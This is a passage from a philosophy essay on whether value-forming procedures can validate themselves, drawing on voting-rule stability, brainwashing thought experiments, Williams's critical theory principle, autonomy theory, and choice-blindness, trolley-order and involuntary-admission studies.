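Voters judge a voting rule by preferences that don't come from the rule. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) study a society that decides between the status quo and a change. A voting rule is a threshold s, and a change passes if at least s people vote for it. They call the rule self-stable if, for every other threshold, fewer than s people would prefer that threshold to s. A society with a self-stable rule would therefore never vote to replace it with another threshold.

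Suppose five of nine voters think the best threshold is 5, a simple majority, and the other four think it is 7. Suppose also that their preferences are single-peaked, meaning each voter likes a threshold less the further it is from her favourite in either direction.

With a threshold of 5, the four stricter voters want to raise it but are one vote short. At 6, five voters want to lower it and four want to raise it, but neither group has six votes. At 7, the five who want a simple majority are two votes short. Thresholds of 5, 6 and 7 therefore all survive. Thresholds of 8 and 9 fail because all nine voters prefer 7 to either, and thresholds from 1 to 4 fail because all nine prefer 5 to anything lower.

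The test removes six of the nine candidate thresholds, so it works better here than it did with forecasts. But it doesn't identify the threshold most voters want, since 7 survives even though five of the nine voters prefer 5. Strict rules are hard to replace partly because changing them takes more votes.

In Barbera and Jackson's model, people's preferences over thresholds come from their expectations about future votes. Each voter knows how likely she is to favour change, but not which changes she will favour. In one example, four cautious voters each have a 1 per cent chance of wanting a change and six reformers each have a 99 per cent chance. The reformers' ideal threshold is 4. If exactly three people wanted a change, they would almost certainly all be reformers, but each reformer would have slightly less than an even chance of being one of them. If exactly four people wanted it, her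 chance would be nearly two in three, so she would want the change to go through. The cautious voters' ideal is 8, by similar reasoning. Only thresholds 7 and 8 are self-stable, so simple majority rule fails the test.

Sometimes no voting threshold passes the test. Barbera and Jackson describe five voters whose favourite thresholds are 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 votes. If the threshold is 2, the last two voters have enough votes to raise it to 3, and the first three then have enough to lower it back to 2. Four of the five would vote to lower a threshold of 4 to 3, and all five would vote to replace a threshold of 1 or 5.

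Societies can avoid this instability by using a different rule for changing the rules. Barbera and Jackson show that deciding ordinary questions by simple majority, while requiring unanimity to change that threshold, is always self-stable, because at least one voter will object to raising the threshold and at least one to lowering it. But a separate rule doesn't help if it is too weak. California used to require a two-thirds majority for school bonds, but voters could change this requirement by a simple majority. In 2000 they lowered it to 55 per cent in a vote that passed with 53.4 per cent.

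### Only dictators always choose themselves

A self-stable rule stays in place unless enough people agree on a particular replacement. In *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000), the economist Semih Koray considered the stricter requirement that a rule choose itself from a list of rivals. Each of his rules picks a single winner from any finite set of options, given every voter's ranking of them. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, by Koray and Slinko, explains that voters are assumed to care only about results, so they rank rules by the options those rules would pick. Applying a rule to these new rankings shows whether it picks itself. Voters are indifferent between rules that pick the same option, and a rule passes if it wins under at least one way of breaking these ties.

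A voting rule can quite easily select itself for a particular set of rankings. Koray and Slinko give an example with nineteen voters and four options in which four common voting rules pick four different winners. When the voters use any of these rules to choose among the four rules, it picks itself. The test would therefore not help them choose a rule, just as it did not help the undecided man.

A voting rule is neutral if it treats all the options alike, and unanimous if it picks any option that everyone ranks first. Koray proved that when there are at least three options, a neutral and unanimous rule selects itself for every possible set of rankings and against every finite list of rivals if and only if it is dictatorial, which means that it always picks the favourite option of one particular voter.

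A dictatorship passes because the dictator likes no rule better than one that always gives her what she wants, and only her opinion counts. Other rules can lose to dictatorships, as a simpler example from Koray and Slinko shows. Two voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. Under the Borda rule, each voter gives four points to her first choice, three to her second and so on, so b beats a by nine points to eight. Now suppose the voters could instead let the first voter decide. She would pick a, which two of the three prefer to b, so if they use the Borda rule to choose between the two rules, they will put her in charge.

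The unanimity condition matters too, because without it the test would also pass a rule that always picks one particular person's least favourite option. That rule selects itself every time, since the person dislikes no other rule more. Like counter-induction, it supports itself by reversing the usual standard.

Koray and Slinko think that the full requirement is too strong to be useful, since a rule has to survive comparison with rivals that no society would consider. They therefore study what happens if a constitution bars rules that ever pick an option when everyone prefers another. If the permitted rivals are varied enough, dictatorship still passes, and so does a rule that picks a chosen voter's least favorite among the options to which no other is unanimously preferred. Allowing fewer rivals makes the test easier to pass, though perhaps not for rules that most voters would welcome.

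### Who is judging?

Forecasts and thresholds differ mainly in where the judge's standards come from. The woman with credence 0.7 uses that credence to compare her forecast with other people's, so she is bound to favour her own. Voters who want a threshold of 5 still want it when the threshold is 7, and they may have enough votes to lower it.

The difference disappears if the rule can change what the voters want. If people came to like best whatever threshold they had lived under for a year, every threshold from 1 to 9 would be self-stable, because nobody would prefer another. Idealization is much closer to this case, since the monk judges the monastery by values he acquired there. A dictatorship passes the test for a related reason: the same person's preferences determine both what the rule picks and whether it picks itself.

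Lewis's marble example shows that a judge can reject the method that produced her opinions if she has to consider how it would work for people who have seen different evidence. The parallel for values would be to ask the monk whether the monastery would suit everyone, including people nothing like him. He might well say no, but the question would be a poor test of whether the monastery was right for him, just as the woman with 98 marbles had no reason to doubt her own opinion about the bag.

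The comparison with forecasting fails because the idealizing subjectivist has no independent fact to check procedures against. When two forecasters each prefer their own forecast, they can wait for the weather and see who did better. Lewis can require methods that pass to compete on other grounds because there is something for them to be accurate about. If the monk and the trader each accept the authority of their own course, there may be nothing further for them to find out. Lewis's argument for switching is also less reassuring here. Someone who keeps switching to whatever procedure her latest self defers to may eventually reach one that approves of itself and stop there, but she has no reason to think it is better than the one she started with.

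Elga's point also applies to a procedure whose graduate defers to some other procedure. But it doesn't apply to the selfish woman among the lie detectors, who merely wishes she had different values. That is no more inconsistent than believing something while wishing you didn't.

Letting a person's existing attitudes vote on the candidate idealization procedures would require deciding how much weight each attitude gets. In ordinary voting, there is a definite number of voters, and everyone knows how many votes each one has. Nothing about voting settles how much weight to give Harriet's sadistic desire and how much to give her wish to be rid of it. If each gets one vote, they tie. If the sadistic desire gets no vote because she would reject it on reflection, someone has already chosen how she should reflect.

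A stable result also would not show that Harriet had found the right procedure. Barbera and Jackson say they want to explain which constitutions can last, not which are better. If changing the threshold takes all nine votes, it can last a long time even if eight of the nine voters hate it.

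## Can a process be engineered to ratify whatever it produces?

The monk came to approve of the monastery because he came to love the life there, but someone could also engineer a person's approval separately. Carlsmith remarks that if he can brainwash you into becoming a paperclip maximizer, who wants as many paperclips as possible and cares about nothing else, he can probably do it in a way that makes you call the process idealization, or "seeing the light". You would then approve of the process even though it had given you absurd values.

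A monastery at least has to appeal to something in the men who stay, but a brainwasher can decide to make you value paperclips before he has met you. Your approval afterwards needn't reflect anything about you. For self-ratification to count as a test, something has to rule out approval produced this way.

### Adding approval to any procedure

Suppose a brainwasher has a procedure P that gives a woman the values Y. P might fail the self-ratification test, since she might be furious afterward. He can add a last step, R, that makes her approve of everything he did to her. The longer procedure, P followed by R, then passes the test, and her values are still Y except that she now approves of the procedure.

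R has to make her approve of a process that includes R. He doesn't need a further step to make her approve of R, and another to make her approve of that step, because an attitude can cover a whole process by describing it. If she is glad of whatever happened in the laboratory on Tuesday, her gladness covers the moment she acquired it there. He can also make her prefer the laboratory to every rival procedure and believe that it would have been right about her whatever it had produced, so that she accepts it as an authority as well as a means.

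Deliberate design also removes most of the exceptions to Carlsmith's argument that the test is easy to pass. That argument depends on people approving of the process that gave them their new values, which fails for the woman who came to hate lying because somebody lied to her. A more careful liar would have made her hate all lies except those that make people honest. These values would have differed only slightly from the ones he wanted, since nobody can coherently condemn every lie and approve of the one that changed her, and the procedure would have passed the test.

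### What full knowledge would change

Many idealizing subjectivists require the idealized person to have full information, so the brainwashed woman will have to learn exactly what happened to her. Such knowledge is sometimes enough to change someone's mind. In another of Carlsmith's cases, Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject her feelings if she knew they came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. Presumably Betty thinks people should support a cause on its merits, and would discover that she hadn't.

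Suppose the brainwashed woman watches a recording of her sessions and reads the technician's notes. She learns that he picked paperclips by opening a desk drawer, and that he would have made her love staples if he had found those first. If she approved of the process because she thought it had given her a special insight into paperclips, she will have to give up that belief, and she may stop approving of the process. A careful brainwasher would therefore make her glad of the process because of its results, rather than because of beliefs that the recording could refute.

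In that case she objects to nothing in the recording, because she doesn't care where values come from and the sessions have led to a great many paperclips. She may be alarmed that she nearly came to value staples instead. She will probably read the technician's notes mainly to learn whether the method would make her friends value paperclips too.

If Hume is right that facts alone can't give us ends, we should expect this. The facts about Betty's motives matter to her because she already cares about having good motives, but the facts about the laboratory would matter to the other woman only if she still had an attitude that made her object to them, and the brainwasher controlled which attitudes she kept.

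Showing her the recording beforehand would work much better, since hardly anyone who saw it would sign up. But she would then be refusing because of her present attitudes, and Carlsmith thinks that some people, given their present attitudes, would happily stare at a pattern of pixels that reprogrammed them.

### The novel and the machine

We can distrust brainwashing without a theory, but Carlsmith's egoist novel is much harder to judge. An altruist who learns that the novel would convert her to egoism can't point to a falsehood or a logical error in it. She also can't complain that the author bypassed her judgement, since she would follow the book with her ordinary abilities as a reader.

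The altruist might say that the novel only makes egoism vivid, and that she already understands egoism well enough. But Carlsmith also describes Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would be expected to save several lives, and is still inclined to buy a grand piano. If he imagined more vividly what it means to save those lives, he would want to give the money away, and most altruists would call that an improvement. If vividness improves Denny's judgement, the altruist needs a reason to think it would distort hers when it makes her less generous. She can reply that other people's lives matter more than her own comfort, which is a reasonable thing for an altruist to say, but she would no longer believe it after reading the novel.

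Carl Shulman suggested Carlsmith's other hard case, a variation on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users whatever experiences they like. In this version the machine produces bliss, and people who spend time in it regularly come to regard that time as the highest good. This is because their brains receive very strong reward signals, of the same kind as those that come with travel, fine food or romantic love. A woman who now prioritizes things other than pleasure learns that she would come to agree with the users. They may have an addiction that they happen to endorse, or they may have found out how good these experiences are, in which case she is missing something.

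Sobel's defence of idealization seems to favour trying the machine, since someone who has never been in it may be as badly placed to judge it as someone who has never tasted pineapple is to judge pineapple. But a month in the machine might dull her enjoyment of everything else, and then she could no longer make a fair comparison.

We could ask the users again after a year outside. If they had lost interest, we would have some reason to discount their first answer. If they still longed to go back, we would have learned less, because both addicts and people who had discovered something wonderful would feel that way.

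### Influences that would work with any content

Carlsmith considers a way to separate legitimate persuasion from what he calls mind-hacking, and credits it to discussion with Shulman. If a process would have persuaded someone regardless of its content, that counts against it. His examples are a fiery orator called Bob, who could convince you of anything, and a pattern of pixels with the same power. The objection also applies to the man with the desk drawer, whose method is content-independent because it would have worked equally well with staples.

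Such influences are suspect when they shape ordinary beliefs, because if Bob would have convinced you of something whether or not it was true, your believing it is no evidence that it is true. Carlsmith points out that idealizing subjectivists can't give this explanation for ultimate values.

The proposal also seems to condemn too much. People grow attached to their home town and their family, and would have grown attached to others if they had been raised differently. Evolution could have produced creatures who cared about different things. Carlsmith says only that such attachments are content-independent to some extent, and a child can indeed be miserable enough in a town to hate it for life. Even so, few people would stop loving their parents on learning that they would have loved another couple just as much if that couple had raised them.

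They can take this news calmly because loving your parents doesn't involve thinking that everyone else is mistaken about theirs. But someone whom Bob converted to a religion thinks that her new religion is true and its rivals false, so it should worry her that he could as easily have converted her to a rival. Content-independence therefore seems to threaten claims to be right more than it threatens attachments. This helps the person with a home town somewhat, but it also helps the paperclip maximizer, provided she merely loves paperclips and doesn't claim to have discovered that they are important.

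The experience machine is also hard to classify. Its influence looks content-independent, because users might come to prize counting tiles if the machine paired its reward signals with that activity. But people may come to love travelling in much the same way.

The proposal does not cover some other suspicious influences. The egoist novel converts people through what it describes, and a novel about gardening in the same style would presumably not convert them. Carlsmith worries about ideas that could take over anyone who tries to learn everything. He imagines one that captures every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take, and is still in some sense wrong. Such an idea would succeed entirely because of its content, and everyone it captured would presumably be pleased with the result.

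### When power produces its own acceptance

Under Bernard Williams's critical theory principle, which he proposed for politics, someone's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. Williams thought political rule differs from successful conquest in that the rulers can offer each subject an acceptable justification of their power. He added the principle because rulers who run the schools and newspapers can manufacture acceptance.

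Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, also quotes a version from Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness*, in which a person who learns that the "sole reason" she accepts a moral claim is that somebody's power made her accept it has no reason to go on accepting it. Williams imagines disadvantaged people reflecting on their belief that the system is just. They hold this belief because their instructors taught it to them, and the instructors' authority comes from the system. The people then ask whether they have any independent way to assess that authority.

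Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, calls this kind of situation a power loop. An authority tries to justify itself to people under its power, but the attempt is an exercise of that power, so it raises the question it was supposed to settle. Newey thinks a justification in a power loop may still succeed, and he doubts that Williams's principle can identify those that fail.

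Newey reads the principle as a test of whether people would accept the regime if it had not used force on them. A citizen indoctrinated as a child could have lived many different lives without the indoctrination, and in some of them she would have supported the regime anyway. Newey also compares political education with the perhaps coercive teaching of Boyle's Law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. Coercion doesn't make the law false or the pupils wrong to accept it. But the pupils can check the law with a sealed syringe and a pressure gauge, and the monk can't check his values that way.

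Other critics argue that Williams wasn't entitled to the principle because he was a political realist, meaning here that he wanted standards for politics to come from politics itself and not from a prior morality. Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, reports an argument by Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene that Williams had three ways to defend the principle, none of them promising. He could say that it is wrong to use power to influence people's values, but that is the kind of moral judgement he wanted to avoid. He could say that power which produces its own acceptance isn't truly political, but then he would simply be preferring his account of politics to that of the sociologist Max Weber, who thought rulers could produce acceptance and still be legitimate. Or he could try to show that a state that produces its own acceptance has failed to solve the basic problem of securing order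 and cooperation, which they think would be very hard.

Aytac objects that the principle detects circularity, a fault in how people form beliefs, whereas Williams wanted it to detect domination. He describes a ruler who discriminates against one group, which gives everyone else a strong sense of shared identity. They accept her rule only because they identify with her. Her power produced their acceptance, so the principle disqualifies it, but she didn't exercise that power over them. Aytac compares them to a citizen who relaxes when the police arrest a violent man, and then becomes careless about other dangers. The arrest influenced her without anyone coercing her. Aytac would narrow the principle so that it disqualifies acceptance only when the rulers exercise the power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept their rule.

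Rossi defends a version that is explicitly about evidence. He compares rulers who produce belief in their own legitimacy to a scholar who referees his own paper. The scholar might be the paper's best critic, but an editor who knowingly relied on his report would be reckless, because self-refereeing isn't a reliable way to find out whether papers are good. Similarly, "father knows best" is not a reliable belief when a patriarchal family has drummed it into its children. The AI company Anthropic makes a related point in its 2026 constitution for its Claude models. The company says that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right.

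Rossi uses this to attempt the defence Cozzaglio and Greene thought difficult. If a state has distorted people's understanding of how it works, they can't tell whether it has solved the basic problem of politics or only disguised its domination of them. His version needs no moral premise about manipulation. It also applies by degrees, since he thinks the more unequally a society distributes power, the more suspicious we should be of the stories that support that distribution.

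### From a state to one person

An idealizing subjectivist who wants to exclude the brainwasher has much the same options that Cozzaglio and Greene gave Williams, and they raise similar problems. She could say that shaping people's values in a laboratory is wrong, which is true, but the paperclip maximizer doesn't share that value judgement. She could say that brainwashing isn't idealization, but then she would need an account of idealization that explains why. Or she could follow Rossi and say that the resulting approval is unreliable.

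Reliability is harder to make sense of here than in politics. Rossi's example of a legitimation story that evidence can refute is the account of ethnic origins officially used to support apartheid in South Africa, which historians and ethnographers could show was false. Evidence could also help the woman if the brainwasher had told her that paperclips cure diseases. But if she simply wants more paperclips, her desire is not a claim about anything, so evidence cannot refute it.

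Part of Rossi's argument still holds, namely that debunking a story in favour of an institution implies nothing directly about the institution. Similarly, an editor who discards a review because the reviewer wrote the paper has not concluded that the paper is bad. So we can refuse to count the paperclip maximizer's gratitude as evidence for the laboratory without first deciding whether her values are mistaken.

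Applied strictly, though, this rule excludes all self-ratification. In the test, a person judges the procedure that formed her, and some of what she judges with will always have come from that procedure. Williams's phrase "sole reason" allows an exception when she has other grounds for approval, but a thorough enough brainwasher would leave her with no other grounds.

Aytac's extra condition doesn't carry over well either. His distinction between insiders and the people the state coerces makes sense because he wants to know whom the state dominates. But a person who wants to know which values are really hers has as much reason to worry about unintended influence as about deliberate influence. The novelist may never have meant to convert anyone, and has no power over the altruist, who can put the book down whenever she likes. That makes the novelist innocent, but it doesn't settle whether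 the altruist should keep reading.

### Does it matter how the values got there?

Philosophers who write about autonomy have argued for decades over people whose values, like the paperclip maximizer's, were engineered. Harry Frankfurt holds that people act freely and are responsible for what they do if they identify with the desires that move them, however they came to have those desires. Identifying with a desire means, roughly, wanting it to move you and not being at odds with yourself about it. He accepts that if a manipulator gave someone an entirely new character, that person would be responsible for acting on it, since circumstances outside our control, he says, formed everyone's character.

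The philosopher Alfred Mele replied with a story in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests and works shorter hours. Their dean wants more publications, so he hires brainwashers to study Ann and give Beth her values. They also erase any of Beth's old values that compete with philosophy. Beth wakes up eager to work, reflects on her new priorities and endorses them wholeheartedly.

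If only the present matters, Beth is as autonomous as Ann, because they now have the same values and the same attitudes towards them. Mele thinks she plainly isn't. Ann developed her values over years in which she could examine and revise them, while the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to examine and revise hers.

This gives Mele an answer to Frankfurt's point about upbringing, since parents can't bypass a capacity that a small child doesn't have yet. The answer is reasonable, but a rule based on it alone would also excuse brainwashing that began in infancy.

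John Christman's proposal is closer to self-ratification. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he held that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing can have interfered with her ability to reflect. Beth would surely have resisted the dean. A harder case is a girl who fought violin lessons for years and grew up to love playing, because her parents overcame her resistance and most people would still say the love is her own.

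In later work, Christman asked instead whether a person would feel alienated from an attitude if she reflected, in a variety of conditions, on how she came to have it. The violinist passes this test. Beth may pass too, because the dean's brainwashers could have made sure that nothing in her history would bother her. Christman can exclude Beth because he also requires that no distorting influence produce the person's acceptance. But an idealizing subjectivist who borrows this requirement will have to say what makes an influence distorting, which she had hoped to use the test to find out.

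These philosophers disagree about whether Beth is autonomous and responsible, but answering that wouldn't settle what is good for her. Even if Mele is right that her love of philosophy is not autonomous, it would be cruel to lock her out of the library, because she would now be miserable without it. But if Beth had asked beforehand which values she should try to live by, the fact that the dean could make her love philosophy would have been no reason to choose it. Idealization raises the kind of question Beth would have asked beforehand, because the person has not gone through the procedure, may never do so, and wants to know whether she has any reason to accept its results.

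Mele's condition seems right for that purpose. An idealizing subjectivist can defend it by saying that values are more plausibly a person's own if she reached them with her own capacities for judgement. The condition excludes the laboratory whatever its graduates think of it, which self-ratification can't do. It doesn't exclude the egoist novel, because the altruist would read it with the same capacities she uses for everything else.

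### Being glad afterwards

Approval may not be a reason to do what leads to it, even when nothing is wrong with the approval. Elizabeth Harman argues this in "'I'll Be Glad I Did It' Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires" (2009). People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad afterwards, and often they are right. For example, someone who doesn't feel like marking essays tonight may do it anyway because she will be glad tomorrow that she has finished.

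Harman's counterexamples include the parents of a deaf baby who could give him a cochlear implant. If they don't, he will grow up deaf, and his deafness will help to shape his friendships, his interests and the way he lives. They will love him as he is and be glad that they did not make him someone so different. Harman thinks that the parents can correctly predict this preference and that it will be reasonable, but that it gives them no reason now to refuse the implant. Many deaf people would dispute her assumption that the parents ought to choose the implant, but the argument needs only some case in which a choice is wrong and later love makes it reasonable to be glad of it. She also discusses Parfit's example of a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby now, although she could give a child a better start if she waited. The girl will probably never wish that her child didn't exist.

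These parents differ from the paperclip maximizer. Nobody manipulated them, they know all the relevant facts, and we would think less of them if they did not come to feel as they do. Their gladness is a proper response to someone they love, but they love him as he is only because of how they chose. If they had chosen the implant, they would have loved the boy who grew up with it and been glad they had chosen it.

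Tomorrow's relief is a good reason for the teacher to mark essays tonight because she already wants the work finished, and she can use the prediction to get what she wants. A prediction about idealization can be useful in the same way. Denny may already care about strangers, and if so, the prediction that he would be glad to have given up the piano is evidence about what he cares about now. The altruist learns only that the novel would give her a new concern for herself and that she would be glad to have it. If she leaves the book unread and spends the next ten years helping people, she will probably be glad of that too.

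## How easily is people's endorsement of their own values produced or reversed?

Mele stipulates that Beth endorses the values the dean's brainwashers give her. Psychologists can't do anything so drastic to volunteers, but they have tricked people about their own moral opinions and changed the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas. Researchers have also asked psychiatric patients whether hospitals were right to admit them against their will. All these people had limited time and information, and experimenters deceived some of them, so the results are about actual reflection. They bear on ideal reflection only indirectly, by showing what an idealization procedure might have to correct.

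### Defending the opposite opinion

In a choice blindness experiment, researchers secretly replace a person's choice with a different one and ask her to explain the replacement as if she had chosen it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with moral opinions. They approached people in a park in Sweden, and 160 agreed to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half of them rated general principles, such as that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The rest rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

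The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When a participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning, next to the ratings she had already given. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should not monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should. The experimenter then asked her to read aloud and explain three of her answers, two of which had been reversed.

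Participants missed slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. Based on their unanimous judgements, 53 per cent of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original answer. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals. People were more likely to notice when their original answer was more extreme, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when that answer was at the end of the scale.

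Politeness probably doesn't explain much of this. Hall and colleagues told participants that nobody would judge their opinions, and participants could easily correct an answer, since anyone can misread a form. Afterwards the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick. They counted anyone who claimed to have felt that something was wrong as having noticed.

It is harder to say how far the participants had really changed their minds. Most people can think of something to say for either side of a question about welfare and personal integrity, and someone who believes she ticked "agree" may defend that answer without believing it. The experimenters also explained the trick at the end of the session, so they could not find out whether the new opinions would last.

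The experiment also tested only part of what self-ratification requires, because nobody asked the participants to endorse the process that had produced the opinions they endorsed. Few people would think a glued slip of paper is a good way to settle their views on surveillance. The results make it more plausible that people can sincerely defend values that came from somewhere else, but don't show that people will also approve of where those values came from.

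### A week later

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, kept the deception going for longer. They asked people on a university campus to rate political statements by marking a line from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One statement was that the Swedish state should take over elementary schools from local councils. The software then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint, and the experimenter went through them with them. Half of the participants only had to state their answers, while the other half also had to give their reasons. Everyone rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

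The final sample of 140 people accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. The table shows how often participants' later ratings were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original ones.

| Original answer | Opposite side a few minutes later | Opposite side after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted the change | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected the change | 10% | 10% |
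| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

The first row may exaggerate the effect. Participants tended to accept changes to opinions they had been less sure of, which they might have been more likely to change anyway. Since the software chose at random which answers to alter, a fairer comparison includes every altered answer, whether or not the participant corrected it. After a week, about a quarter of the altered answers were on the opposite side, compared with 12 per cent of the unaltered ones. The average effect shrank over the week from about 13 points on the scale to about 5. This is still impressive for an intervention that took a few minutes, but most people had kept or returned to their original position.

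Among people who accepted a false answer, those who had to give reasons for it moved about ten points further than those who only acknowledged it. If giving reasons has this effect, it is a problem for idealization, because much of what people call reflection is finding reasons for what they think they already believe. But the same caution applies, because people who had to give reasons also corrected slightly more of the changes. When Strandberg and colleagues counted all the altered answers, having to give reasons made no clear difference. They report that a second experiment, with 232 people, fully replicated their findings. In that experiment, people who did better on a short test of analytical thinking corrected more of the changes, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

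Other experiments have had mixed results. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions, and participants noticed no more than 22 per cent of the changes. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* reports a similar study in Argentina, where the altered answers did not change how people intended to vote. Participants were less confident of altered answers than of genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so they may have retained some sense of their original opinions. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found that false feedback changed people's preferences immediately. According to Strandberg and colleagues,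 the choices were between faces and the effect had gone a week later. *Depolarizing American voters* claims only that false feedback can make people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily".

An idealized participant would know about the trick, but might still keep the opinion it produced. Strandberg and colleagues revealed the trick only after the last ratings, so their figures don't show how many people would have done this. Some might have had good reason to. Suppose a woman defending an answer she never gave thinks of an argument for state control of schools that is new to her. The software's influence on her was content-independent, since it would have reversed any other answer just as readily. But her argument is about schools, and learning how she came to think of it doesn't refute it.

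### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Trained philosophers might seem harder to influence, especially on dilemmas they teach. In one famous case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, you can save the five only by pushing a man into its path. Most people think pushing him is worse. One explanation is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than harming someone as a side effect of achieving it. The man's body stops the boxcar, whereas the death on the side track does nothing to save the five.

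Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented cases like these in different orders. Their sample included about 280 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, according to Cushman and Greene (2011). Participants tended to condemn pushing in either order. They tended to accept using the switch if they read about it first, but to condemn it if they read about pushing first. Order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else.

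At the end, the researchers asked whether participants accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 per cent of the philosophers who had read the switch case first endorsed it, against 46 per cent of those who had read about pushing first. The questionnaire also included a pair of cases about moral luck, the question of whether, for example, a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. When the order of both pairs favoured the doctrine, 70 per cent of philosophers endorsed it, compared with 28 per cent when the order of both worked against it. Among those with a doctorate and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent.

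All the philosophers had read the same cases before they answered. If the order of the cases alone can determine which principle a specialist accepts, then giving people all the relevant information may not be enough to make them agree. This is the worry behind path dependence. Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophers use their skill with such cases less to apply principles consistently than to choose principles that rationalize judgements they have already made.

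But Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find the effect on the principle when they looked for it again in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, from departments they had not contacted before. This time 59 per cent of the philosophers who read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62 per cent of the other philosophers, a small difference in the direction opposite to the one predicted. The margin of error allows for an effect of about 6 points in the predicted direction, but not for the original 16.

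The second study left out the moral luck cases, so it did not test the largest of the earlier shifts, and only 66 philosophers who had not heard of the earlier research took the version closest to the original. Still, the claim that order changes philosophers' principles needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The effect of order on judgements about particular cases is much better established. In the 2015 study, 24 per cent of participants who read about the switch first rated pushing and switching the same, compared with 45 per cent of those who read about pushing first. The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on each case, but order influenced them just as much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found no smaller effect among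 philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said their opinions were already stable. A guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), says that later studies have confirmed these findings. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, nevertheless defends ethicists' use of thought experiments against sceptics who draw on such results.

This is good evidence against trusting first reactions just because a professor has them. It is weaker evidence about reflection, because participants in the reflective group typically spent a minute and a half on their first case, whereas idealizing subjectivists imagine people thinking for years. An idealized philosopher could also read the cases in every order and notice when her opinions changed.

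She would still have to decide which of those opinions to keep. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order changes people's judgements only of acts they normally accept, and only immediately after a case in which they reject the proposed act. (The 2015 study found a small effect on pushing too.) If the 2012 paper is roughly right, an idealization procedure could protect people's usual opinion of the switch by always presenting it first. But that would favour everyone who thinks the two cases differ, and someone who thinks they are alike could just as reasonably ask to start with pushing.

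A reader of Schwitzgebel's post asked what would happen if the researchers told philosophers about the order effect and let them answer again. Schwitzgebel didn't know, but thought the information might reduce the effect, or might increase it by making people more anxious to be consistent. He added that their answers might stabilize in a way that doesn't track the moral truth, though an idealizing subjectivist can't describe the worry that way.

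### Approving of a compulsory admission

Compulsory psychiatric treatment comes closer to the self-ratification test, because researchers can ask people to judge the process they have been through. In *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2010) interviewed 2,326 patients in 11 European countries within a week of an involuntary admission, and tried to interview them again one month and three months after it. They asked, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and the researchers counted scores above 5 as approval.

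After one month, 55 per cent of patients approved of their admission, and after three months, 63 per cent did. The three-month figure ranged from 46 per cent at the Swedish site to 86 per cent at the Italian one, and differences in diagnosis, symptoms and social background did not explain the variation between countries. The other 37 per cent includes people who chose the midpoint, so only about a quarter of all patients leaned towards calling the admission wrong. These results show that going through a process doesn't automatically lead people to approve of it, although the hospitals, unlike Carlsmith's brainwasher, were not trying to produce approval.

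The percentages also leave out many people. Of the 4,651 eligible patients, 728 left before researchers could ask them to take part, 771 were too unwell and 826 refused. Of the 2,326 who took part, 1,497 answered the question at three months. The approval rate among participants would have been about 41 per cent if all those who did not answer had disapproved, and about 76 per cent if they had all approved.

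Dropout could even explain the rise in approval between the two interviews. The percentages imply that about 950 patients approved at one month and about 940 at three months, while the number who did not approve fell from about 780 to about 550. The totals would look the same whether many patients came to see their admission differently or hardly anyone did and dissatisfied patients stopped giving interviews. Priebe and colleagues found that the patients they followed up resembled the original group in characteristics such as age, sex and diagnosis. This is only mildly reassuring, because people with the same diagnosis can have very different opinions of a hospital.

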